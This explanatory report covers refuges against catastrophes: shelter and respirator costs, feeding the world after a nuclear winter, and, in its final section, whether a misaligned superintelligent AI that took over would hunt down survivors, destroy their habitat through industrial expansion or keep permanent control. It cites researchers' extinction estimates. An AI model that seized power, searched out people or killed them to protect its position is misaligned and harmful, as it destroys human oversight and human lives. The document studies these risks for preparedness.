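| | Permanently staffed refuge | Inflatable shelter | Respirators and cleaned indoor air |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | About 150 in Jebari's plan | Four to six per unit | 12–45 million essential workers in the United States, while others stay at home |
| Duration | Years, perhaps decades | One year's food in the estimate, longer with more stores | About six months per set of filters where there is little dust |
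| Cost | $100–300 million per bunker (Snyder-Beattie and Alley), $2 billion or more (Jebari) | Under $10,000 per person in materials (Horn) | $20–80 per respirator (Snyder-Beattie) |
| Status | Proposed | Most parts on sale, whole system untested at 14 logs | Respirators in use, emergency methods for buildings mostly unproven |

Snyder-Beattie and Alley call their figure a ballpark estimate and say that they lacked expertise in logistics. It works out to between $0.7 million and $2 million per person for 150 people. They justify the expense by arguing that the same infrastructure would be much cheaper on Earth than in a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, and would give almost as much protection against a pandemic.

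Horn's cost estimates for a shelter add up to $46,400, including $10,300 for the bubble and $3,900 for filters and ducts. That is $7,733 per person for six people, but the first units hold up to four, which makes it $11,000 per person with food for four. The total leaves out labour, the well and furniture, and includes only one protective suit. Horn's first design is meant to be comfortable as well as safe, and is based on the inflatable rooms of "bubble hotels". He expects that larger, plainer units could hold more people for the same money.

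At that price, mainly wealthy households would buy one before a crisis. Horn promises that households could copy the design freely in an emergency, but made that promise before the company had outside investors, who might object. Some critics add that people with a private way out may care less about preventing the catastrophe, but that is a guess, and so is the opposite view. Unequal access is a more certain problem, and public purchase would largely solve it. Finland and Switzerland have shelter places for almost everyone who lives there, though Snyder-Beattie estimates that those shelters would cover only about 0.2% of the world's population.

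Respirators would protect far more people per dollar than sealed refuges. Snyder-Beattie prefers elastomeric respirators, which are reusable, made of rubber and typically let in less than 1% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters the air breathed out, transmission falls by a factor of about 10,000 (100 × 100). This might stop even the most contagious person-to-person pathogen. He hopes to equip 30 million American workers for less than $500 million, or under $17 each, which is below current prices. He notes that some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. The American government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024.

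People still have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so Snyder-Beattie also wants to make ordinary buildings safer, which he calls "biohardening". Options include ultraviolet light, disinfectant vapours and filters improvised from household insulation. His goal is a guide that would let randomly chosen people retrofit a building within two weeks and gain three to five logs of protection (a 1,000- to 100,000-fold reduction in exposure). That would protect people very well in a pandemic that spreads from person to person. But with mirror bacteria at the level Patel and colleagues assume, even five logs of protection would let nearly 900 bacteria a year reach each person.

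Two weeks is also ambitious. In *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) estimated that deploying improvised air cleaners, such as Corsi-Rosenthal boxes made from a fan and ordinary ventilation filters, would take about a year in developed regions and about five years worldwide. They conclude that preparation should include other technologies.

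### Who has paid for refuges

Interest in refuges grew quickly in 2022. Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list appeared in January, and the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropic fund, later included shelters against biological weapons among the projects it wanted to support. Fønix launched in June with a plan to collect 100 ideas, choose the best and then build. In Horn's preliminary scores, isolated island communities ranked first (7.8) and protection for uncontacted peoples second (7.6), while sealed and upgraded homes scored 7.0 and an underground bunker 5.3. The project concentrated on hazards that would not actively seek out survivors, so it excluded malicious superintelligent AI.

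FTX and its fund collapsed that November. By May 2023 the Fønix announcement carried a note that it was quite outdated, and Horn was instead continuing earlier work by other shelter researchers, which led to the inflatable design and his company. EA Forum's *Refuges* page, which collects such proposals, also lists an August 2022 workshop on shelters and research on the social side of confined spaces. The staffed refuge that Snyder-Beattie and Alley described is still only a proposal.

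Snyder-Beattie's plan has since moved towards protecting whole populations. Its four pillars are protective equipment, biohardening, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures, and he thinks the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his team believes the plan could at least halve the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes. That estimate comes from the plan's designers, and much of the plan depends on methods that nobody has validated yet.

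Open Philanthropy also helped fund the RAND report, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Patel and colleagues recommend a six-month research project costing tens of millions of dollars, followed by prototype shelters. They would build the first finished shelters for the American chain of command and the workers it needs, and stockpile materials for everyone else.

Coefficient Giving's April 2026 biosecurity *Request for Proposals* asks for cheap ways to disinfect indoor air, simple devices to check whether respirators fit, and efforts to persuade philanthropists to pay for national stockpiles. In most pandemics these would help far more people than a bunker, but they would not replace a crew that was already isolated when a pathogen began to spread unnoticed.

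## How would people be fed if sunlight were blocked for years?

After a nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the explosions, including in countries that were not bombed. Billions of people would need new sources of food within a year or two, and would depend on them for several more years. Researchers have identified possible sources, but they disagree about how dark and cold a nuclear war would make the world, and nobody knows whether a damaged economy could produce the food in time.

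### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how nuclear war could block sunlight for years. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast wave starts more. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising column of hot air carries soot with it. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, causing a nuclear winter in which the land cools, less rain falls and harvests fail.

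Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting weather in models of fisheries and of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat). The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

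| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food at the end of Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

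If a nuclear war released 150 million tonnes of soot, the air over farmland would cool by up to 15 °C, and calories from crops would fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. Even 5 million tonnes would cut crop calories by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. Fishing could not fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

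The last column depends heavily on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and half the grain that livestock normally eat goes to people. Each country then feeds as many of its people as it can, at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. They also assume that farmers do not switch crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces resilient food. These assumptions make the famine worse than it might be. But the estimate also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the destruction of roads and ports, so it is best read as a rough estimate of what would happen if people adapted very little.

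For the smaller wars, distribution matters more than the total harvest. If people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the same model, stopping food trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food even without a war. That is more than the 255 million in the table's first row, where people also eat some of the animals' grain. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would be far too little food however people shared it. About a billion people would still have enough to eat, so resilient food would mainly prevent mass death and the collapse that might follow.

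### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues argued in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that even a small nuclear war could change the climate for years. They simulated a war in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals at the time, hit cities in the subtropics. They attributed the large effect to the amount of fuel in modern cities and to strong sunlight, which heats the dark smoke so that it rises high into the stratosphere, where little can remove it.

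A group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of war. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues modelled the fireball and the spread of the fire before modelling the climate. Most of the soot in their simulations stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, so the cooling was slight and brief, mostly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two camps and reports that they disagree about how much soot the fires would send up and what kind of fire would follow a bomb on a crowded city.

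The amount of fuel may explain much of this. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory combined a model of single fire plumes with a model of the global atmosphere. When the simulated fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre of ground, the soot soon fell out and the world did not cool. When they burned 16 grams, the soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years. The effect on sunlight therefore depends on how much of a modern city would burn, which nobody has measured well.

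Smoke from very large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for many months. Xia and colleagues say this makes them more confident in their simulations. It supports the idea that sunlight lifts smoke, but those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

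The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It reviewed existing research, ran no models of its own and did not link any particular war to a particular outcome. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would behave. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half of the 4,400 that Xia and colleagues use, and the committee noted that countries would probably fire about half of their arsenals. Given this, 150 million tonnes looks like a worst case. The committee wants several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A few months later, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

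Resilient food may be worth developing even if a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause a nuclear winter. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of about 1% a year for nuclear war and 0.01% a year for an eruption large enough to darken the sky. If only one nuclear war in a hundred caused a nuclear winter, nuclear winter would still be as likely as such an eruption. Both estimates are rough, especially the one for nuclear war. The foods would be useful after either disaster, and an eruption would leave most of the world's factories standing.

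### What people could eat

Most of the work on these foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded about nine years ago. Rivers and colleagues, nearly all of them from ALLFED, combined its studies of individual foods into one model of the 150-million-tonne nuclear winter.

The table lists their responses, from steps a government could order at once to those that need new factories. Each response's contribution is the extra share of the world's people who would get 2,100 kilocalories a day if countries did not trade food.

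| Response | Input | Start in the model | Contribution | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing stores | Grain stocks, early harvests, preserved meat | At once | 8 points | Enforcing it while shops are still full |
| Cutting waste and diverting feed and biofuel | Mostly maize and soybeans | Waste at once, biofuel by month 6, feed by month 12, or sooner by law | 28 points | Slow markets unless the law is ready |
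| Cool-tolerant crops | Seed, fertiliser, tropical farmland | Planting in month 2, harvests from month 10 | 2–6 points | Seed, fertiliser, farmers' inexperience |
| Simple greenhouses | Plastic film, frames, farmland | Month 2 | 2–6 points | Cost |
| Seaweed | Rope, coastal water | Month 1 | 2–6 points | Rope and drying |
| Sugar from plant fibre | Wood, other fibrous plants, paper mills | Month 2 | 2–6 points | Number and location of mills |
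| Protein from microbes | Natural gas, new factories | Month 2, building until month 33 | 2–6 points | Capital and construction |

Rationing moves food from the first months, when people would otherwise eat as usual, to the coldest years, without increasing the total. Diverting animal feed to people does increase it, because animals return far fewer calories than they eat. Rivers and colleagues estimate that animals eat about six calories for each calorie of eggs or dairy they produce, and more than thirty for each calorie of American beef. Livestock and biofuel now use about 2,800 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, more than a person needs. In a nuclear winter most of those crops would fail too, so diverting them could replace only part of the lost food.

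Even in the coldest years, the tropics might be warm enough for crops that now grow in cooler places, such as potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed. Planting them there would raise world crop output in the coldest year from 11% of normal to 17%. If trade continued, the switch would add about 350 kilocalories per person per day over the first four and a half years, a sixth of what a person needs.

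The greenhouses would be plastic sheets over simple frames. Plants inside would get less light than in open fields, but they would be warmer and the air would be more humid. The model includes 190 million hectares of greenhouses, an area about the size of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues think people could build more within three years, but the food would be expensive and demand for it might be too low.

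Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light and grows fast on ropes in coastal water. Rivers and colleagues limit it to 10% of anyone's calories because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine. They would add 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, nearly the area of Luxembourg. This would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, some 300 times the 2016 rate of world production, though they say today's plastics industry could supply the raw material. They cite as a precedent seaweed farms in the South China Sea, which grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 square kilometres) in 2011. They would need to add 140 times that final area every day. People would also have to dry the harvest in cold, humid weather.

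Paper mills already break wood down into fibre. With some new equipment, a mill could split the cellulose in that fibre into sugar that people can digest. In the model, two-thirds of the world's mills switch to making sugar, which makes it the quicker of the two factory foods. But sugar provides only energy. *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar* proposes getting protein as well as sugar from grasses and from legumes such as alfalfa and clover.

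Microbial protein is a powder made by drying bacteria fed on gas, and fish farms can already use it as feed. It is rich in protein and other nutrients, but the factories are expensive and take longer to build than a mill takes to convert. In the model, construction stops after month 33 because a factory finished later would have too few years to repay its cost.

Nobody could live on any one of these foods. Rivers and colleagues count only calories and rely on a separate study for the claim that a planned mixture could largely meet people's other nutritional needs.

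### How long the stores would last

The world's food stocks amount to roughly six months of consumption, more just after the northern harvest and less just before it. A nuclear winter could last a decade or more. Rationing can make these stocks last longer, but new food has to replace them before they run out.

A simple calculation gives the deadline. Let S be the stores, measured in months of everyone's needs, and m the share of needs that ordinary farming no longer meets. New foods start arriving in month d and increase steadily until they fill the whole gap in month T. Before month d the stores have to cover all of m. Between d and T they have to cover half of m on average. They last long enough if

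m × (d + T) ÷ 2 ≤ S, or d + T ≤ 2S ÷ m

With six months of stores and half of all food missing, the month when new food first arrives (d) and the month when it fills the gap (T) can add up to at most 24. If the first new food arrives in month 2, the world has until month 22 to fill the gap. If it arrives in month 10, when the first relocated crops would be ready, the world has until month 14. If 80% of food is missing, the limit falls to 15, so food that starts arriving in month 2 must fill the gap by month 13.

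In reality the missing share would start small and grow as the cold deepened, leaving more time at the beginning. But the calculation explains why so much work has to start early in the model. Rationing begins at once, seaweed farms follow a month later, and in month 2 farmers plant different crops while engineers start on greenhouses, mills and protein plants. Some of these would have to produce food on a large scale by the end of the first year, and together they would have to close the gap during the second. A country with small food stores, such as Nigeria, would have even less time. If trade stopped, Nigeria would run short within six months, and most new food would come too late to help.

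Storing enough food to last for years would be slow and expensive for governments. Rivers and colleagues count a tonne of dry food as 4 million kilocalories, so one person needs about 0.19 tonnes a year. Five years of food for eight billion people comes to 7.7 billion tonnes, almost twice the world's annual harvest. At an illustrative price of $250 a tonne, the food would cost $1.9 trillion, not including warehouses. If the world set aside 5% of every harvest, filling the stores would take 39 years. The buying would also raise food prices during those years, harming the hundreds of millions of people who already eat too little, even if the famine never came.

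Smaller reserves are easier to defend. When half of all food is missing, one extra month of stores allows d + T to be four months longer. For a poor country that imports much of its food, such a reserve might be the most useful preparation available.

### What adaptation and trade could achieve

Rivers and colleagues mainly estimate what share of the world's minimum calorie needs people could meet in the worst month, with and without international food trade.

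| | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, some feed and biofuel diverted | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing as well, and people always fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| All the resilient foods as well | 68% | 109% |

The figure is 15% with no adaptation and no trade, while with all the measures combined there is slightly more than enough food for everyone. The resilient foods add 17 points without trade and 40 points with it, because trade lets people eat food that the producing countries cannot use. For example, a country with a long coast could grow more seaweed than its people could eat, and one with many paper mills could make sugar for its neighbours.

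If the resilient foods delivered less than about three-quarters of the planned amount, the total would fall below 100% even with perfect trade. The model also optimizes the timing for each food with full knowledge of future conditions. Rivers and colleagues describe the result as a best case and treat their figures as an upper limit on how many people would survive. They claim that feeding everyone is possible in principle, not that it is likely.

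### Tests, plans and money

Researchers have tested very little of this in the real world. Even the crop estimates came from models that nobody had checked in such dim light. PreventionWeb describes a Penn State project that simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six soot scenarios, but adding locations cannot show the effect of a process the model leaves out.

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew wheat, potatoes and canola (a type of rapeseed) in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter (*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, May 2026). Under tropical conditions, at 18–20 °C, wheat yielded 2.1–2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average, while potatoes and canola seemed to do about as well as normal. Under temperate conditions, canola stayed upright, but the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers still recovered 0.6–2.8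 tonnes of wheat per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would lose much of the grain from flattened plants.

The tropical result supports moving crops, but the evidence is thin, with only six pots of wheat and one of each other crop. The collapse of the temperate wheat is worrying for Australia, which ranks highly as an island refuge, because its good prospects in the 2022 study depend on spring wheat growing almost normally. The southern hemisphere would get slightly less smoke than the north, so Australian wheat might do better, but someone should test this. ANFOS, a separate project described by the German science news service idw, is comparing crop models under nuclear winter because earlier studies understated how much the models disagree and left out shortages of fertiliser, seed and labour.

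The next step for the factory foods would be pilot plants. Rivers and colleagues' estimates for the resilient foods assume that someone spends $30–300 million on research and pilots before the catastrophe. ALLFED's own models rate this spending as highly cost-effective, but its actual resources are much smaller. In 2025 it made its first direct appeal for donations on an online forum for effective altruists. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked for $800,000 to keep the team together and continue its research and pilot projects that year, and noted that funders were moving towards AI safety.

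ALLFED still reported new work that year on seaweed cultivation, on making food with electricity and on how vulnerable city water supplies are. In November 2025 it said it had scoped out the technology to feed everyone even in some of the most extreme scenarios, but that "policy and economic pathways still need to be developed".

National planning is at an early stage. Rivers and colleagues want governments to have plans for a loss of sunlight, as some do for tsunamis and nuclear accidents. In 2023 ALLFED and a Spanish-speaking research group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, drafted a proposal for Argentina, which could probably still export food in a nuclear winter. A useful plan would state who has the power to ration food or stop biofuel production, and which factories would convert first. Preparing these decisions costs little, and it is better to settle disagreements about them before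 a war than in the first few months after one.

### Trade, industry and government after a war

Trade is the first weak point. Several countries banned food exports during the rice price rises of 2007–08, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine, all far smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. Bans by a few large exporters can lead others to do the same. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues model trade in the four main staple crops and conclude that the system copes well with small disruptions but badly with large ones.

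Some trade would probably survive. Australia and Argentina would have food to sell, and other countries might send food early in return for supplies later. Rivers and colleagues also argue that a government that expects to produce resilient food has less reason to ban exports. This is plausible, but governments would have to trust a food source that does not yet exist on a large scale while their own people are frightened.

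The second weak point is the assumption that industry survives. The model distributes protein plants among countries according to their industrial capital, and sugar production according to their output of wood pulp. But the war behind its 150 million tonnes of soot includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which have much of the world's industry. Rivers and colleagues do not subtract the factories, power stations and ports that the bombs would destroy. They also leave out the loss of trade in fertiliser, seed and everything else except food. Production of the factory foods is therefore likely to fall furthest below their estimates, and most of these foods could not be made if electricity failed over wide areas. Relocated crops depend less on heavy industry, but they still need seed, fertiliser and some way to move the harvest.

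Feeding people would also depend on working governments. Britain's experience in the Second World War is encouraging, because farmers switched from meat to milk and staple crops, and rationing gave the poorest people a better diet than they had before the war. But Britain had a working government throughout, and meat imports may have contributed to the improvement. After a nuclear war, some governments would be gone, and others would face hoarding, food riots and large numbers of refugees. Saving food for the coldest years would be especially hard, because officials would have to guard full warehouses for two or three years while people outside went hungry.

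## Why might misaligned AI leave no survivors to shelter?

A nuclear winter ends when the soot falls out of the stratosphere, and anyone still alive can then go back to ordinary farming. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that even the worst climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave many "islands of civilization" intact. But he thought a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might leave no survivors if it turned against humanity. Beckstead reached the same conclusion when he classed runaway AI as "overkill".

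The survivor asymmetry depends on four premises:

1. Fallout, soot and most pathogens do not search for survivors, and they become less dangerous with time.
2. An AI that had taken over could search for survivors, change its methods when they failed, and keep looking for as long as it liked.
3. Even if the AI ignored survivors, its industry could destroy the environment they live in.
4. Even if some people lived, they could not regain control of the world, so most of what humanity could have achieved would stay lost.

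A well-hidden refuge with its own food and air might keep its occupants alive despite the AI's searches and industrial activity. They would still have to regain control from the AI for humanity to recover.

### Hazards that fade and an AI that keeps looking

The first premise is true of most hazards that refuges are meant for, but there are exceptions. Cobalt-60 would stay dangerous for decades, mirror bacteria might never go away, and human attackers who wanted everyone dead could hunt for survivors without help from AI.

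A refuge is much more likely to last through recovery if the hazard fades. Suppose a refuge has a 10% chance of failing in its first year. If the danger halves every year after that, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If the danger stays at 10% a year, because an AI keeps looking, the chance of lasting n years is 0.9^n, or about 0.5% after fifty years. Recovery could take much longer than that. A group of 150 people would need roughly 900 years to grow to a million, and would become much harder to hide as it grew. Even if the AI had only a 1% chance of finding the refuge each year, the refuge would have about one chance in 8,500 of staying hidden for 900 years.

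This calculation assumes that each year's search has an independent chance of finding a refuge. If the AI's methods could not detect a particular refuge, searching for longer would not help. The AI would have to invent better methods, so its ability to adapt matters as much as how long it keeps searching.

The AI would also need a reason to search for survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that if humanity had just built one superintelligence, it could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them closely enough to stop every attempt. But AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, concedes that an AI might leave remote populations alone because they would pose no threat,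 at least until they began rebuilding civilisation.

Refuge designers face a tradeoff, because the more a refuge could contribute to recovery, the more reason a dominant AI would have to destroy it. Hanson's hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers would give the AI little reason to look for them, but Jebari's refuge, with its manufacturing equipment, manuals and databases, would pose a far greater threat.

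### An industry that destroys the habitat

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. A participant quoted by AISafety.info said that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult.

AISafety.info argues that survivors would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI did next. A superintelligence that controlled the world could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than people have ever managed. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and antibodies can stop a pathogen, but the AI's industry might keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Long before then, the AI might have covered the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants, or captured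 most of the Sun's light.

Waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. An industry on Earth that started at today's level of energy use would pass that amount after thirteen doublings. The planet would then have to radiate about twice as much heat. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, the average surface temperature would go from about 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. The warming would already be about 9 °C three doublings before waste heat matched absorbed sunlight. Thirteen doublings would take thirteen years if the industry doubled every year, or more than three centuries if it doubled every 25 years.

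No food store or filter would help for long against this. Refuges and resilient food are meant to keep people alive until conditions improve, but in this case conditions would keep getting worse. Even an underground refuge with a nuclear reactor needs somewhere cooler to release its heat.

The premise depends on the AI wanting to expand quickly and do much of it on Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that an AI might not care about growth, or might dislike change. But if several AI systems held some power and even one of them wanted to expand, it would do so unless the others reached an agreement with it or fought it.

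### Survival without recovery

People often use "doom" for several different outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish four:

- Extinction, in which nobody is left.
- Near-extinction, in which the human population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy, in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.
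- Loss of control, in which AI has political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Cappelen and colleagues do not count loss of control as an existential catastrophe. It could be one under a definition that includes a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because the AI would decide how much people could ever achieve. A refuge might turn extinction into near-extinction, but it would not help end AI rule.

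Let s be the amount by which a refuge raises the chance that anyone survives, and r the chance that those survivors later recover. The refuge then lowers the non-recovery probability by

s × r

Suppose that s is ten percentage points both after a nuclear war and after an AI takeover. If r is 50% after the war, the refuge lowers the probability of non-recovery by five points. If r is one in a thousand after the takeover, the refuge lowers that probability by only 0.01 points. The refuge saves people equally well in both cases, but it improves the chance of recovery 500 times as much after the war. These numbers are illustrative, and the real dispute is about how small r would be after a takeover.

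Some people who expect an AI to spare humanity still think r would be tiny. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under Soares's post that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources on security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter thought that assigning several superintelligent AI police to every living person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

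Buterin has a related worry about human dictators. He cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even in the worst empires, rulers could not watch everywhere, so opponents could hide, regroup and eventually improve things. In *My techno-optimism*, he fears that AI could analyse so much surveillance data that nowhere would be left to hide, and that a totalitarian government could stay in power forever. If this fear is reasonable, it applies at least as strongly to an AI that governs for itself.

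The fourth premise is partly true by definition, since a takeover means lasting control, but an AI that seized power might not keep it. An AI needs electricity, chips and spare parts, and people currently make and deliver all of these. If it killed everyone before it could run the whole supply chain itself, it might destroy itself too, as the research organisation AI Impacts points out. Any survivors in a refuge would then come out into a world with no AI in charge, and their chances of recovery would be much like those after a very severe pandemic.

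A careful AI would keep people alive until it could do without them. An AI is more likely to kill them too early if it is reckless, or if it is good at killing people and bad at running an economy.

### Bunkers, submarines, forests and Mars

| Hiding place | How an AI might find it | What would happen if the AI ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep bunker | Building records, deliveries, waste heat | Stores last months or years, perhaps decades with indoor farming and a reactor |
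| Submarine | Naval records, sonar, landings for supplies | Food runs out after five years at most |
| Uncontacted peoples | Existing maps, aircraft, satellites | They live as before until the climate or the forest fails |
| Moon or Mars | Launch records, radio signals, telescopes | Damage on Earth does not reach the settlers, but they need their own industry |

Bunkers are hard to keep secret, because builders, suppliers and banks all know something about them. Beckstead mentions Project Greek Island, a top-secret bunker for the US Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort in West Virginia. A journalist exposed it in 1992, though nobody knows how many other bunkers are still secret. An AI that could read the records of governments, banks and building firms would have far more information than one journalist. A refuge whose builders left no digital records might be harder to find, but they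 would have to buy years of food and equipment without anyone noticing.

Submarines are better hidden, because navies design missile submarines to be hard to find. But they carry limited food, so an AI that could not find a submarine could wait until the crew had to come ashore.

Uncontacted peoples would be easy to find, because campaigners and governments already know roughly where many of them live. An AI that killed only to protect itself might still leave them alone, since they could not build a rival AI. But they depend completely on the forest and the climate, so they would be among the first to suffer if the AI's industry damaged either. They also have no way of regaining control of the world.

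Buterin warns that even Mars may not be safe. A settlement there would escape a pandemic or nuclear winter on Earth, and spacecraft take months to reach it. But nobody lives on the Moon or Mars yet, and an early settlement would die without deliveries from Earth. A self-sufficient settlement could survive without them, but it could also build computers, which would give the AI a reason to attack it. If the AI took most of the Sun's light, Mars would also go dark.

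A refuge in any of these places might last for some time if the AI wasn't searching hard for it, but none offers a plausible way to regain control of the world from an AI that had kept its power.

### Would a dominant AI let people live?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think misaligned AI would leave no survivors. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they say that rushing to build superintelligence would slaughter countless people alive today. In his post, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them for several independent reasons. It could use the energy in living things, it would also want the Sun's energy, and it would not want people to build a competitor. He compares humanity to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the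 car was invented, and says the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

A common reply is that people would cost an AI almost nothing to keep. Yudkowsky addresses this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a gap so that sunlight can still reach the Earth. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight it would give up is

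πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no, and Yudkowsky expects the AI to do the same.

The comparison shows that someone may refuse to give away even a tiny share of what they have. But Arnault's refusal would do a stranger little harm, while the AI's would kill everyone. Many people who would not give a stranger $77 would also not kill one to save $77. So whether the AI would spare people depends mainly on what it wants, and very little on how small a share it would have to give up.

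Christiano's main point in his reply to Soares is that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, between a billionth and a trillionth, that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on respect for gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He thinks the most likely reason humanity would die out is a war between powerful AI systems, in which each had to grow quickly or seize resources from people to win.

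Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction, which he defines as the death of every human within 300 years. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He first considers whether industrial expansion would cause extinction. Keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive. The motive might come from its training, or from a deal with others who cared about humans, possibly including aliens. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient, was racing other AI systems, or neglected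 something so unimportant to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that do not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion causes extinction at 15%.

He adds 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. If expansion does not cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the fighting or killing involved in the takeover does. Together these come to roughly his 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people still die.

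These guesses depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, but he later decided that this was too high. A reader of his notes accepts the structure of the argument but sees only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even slightly, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The reader's figure would make extinction by far the most likely result. Soares also thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He doesn't claim to be certain, though, and allows that humanity might have a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

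Greenblatt's breakdown suggests roughly how much a refuge could help. In the 15% of takeovers where expansion causes extinction, the refuge's surroundings would become unlivable. In the 4% where the AI wants to kill or alter people, it would probably search for them. A refuge is most likely to work in the remaining 5% or so, where people die because killing them helps the AI win. The AI might leave alone anyone who stayed hidden until it was secure. If refuges saved humanity in half of those cases, which is optimistic, the chance of extinction after a takeover would fall from 25% to about 22.5%.

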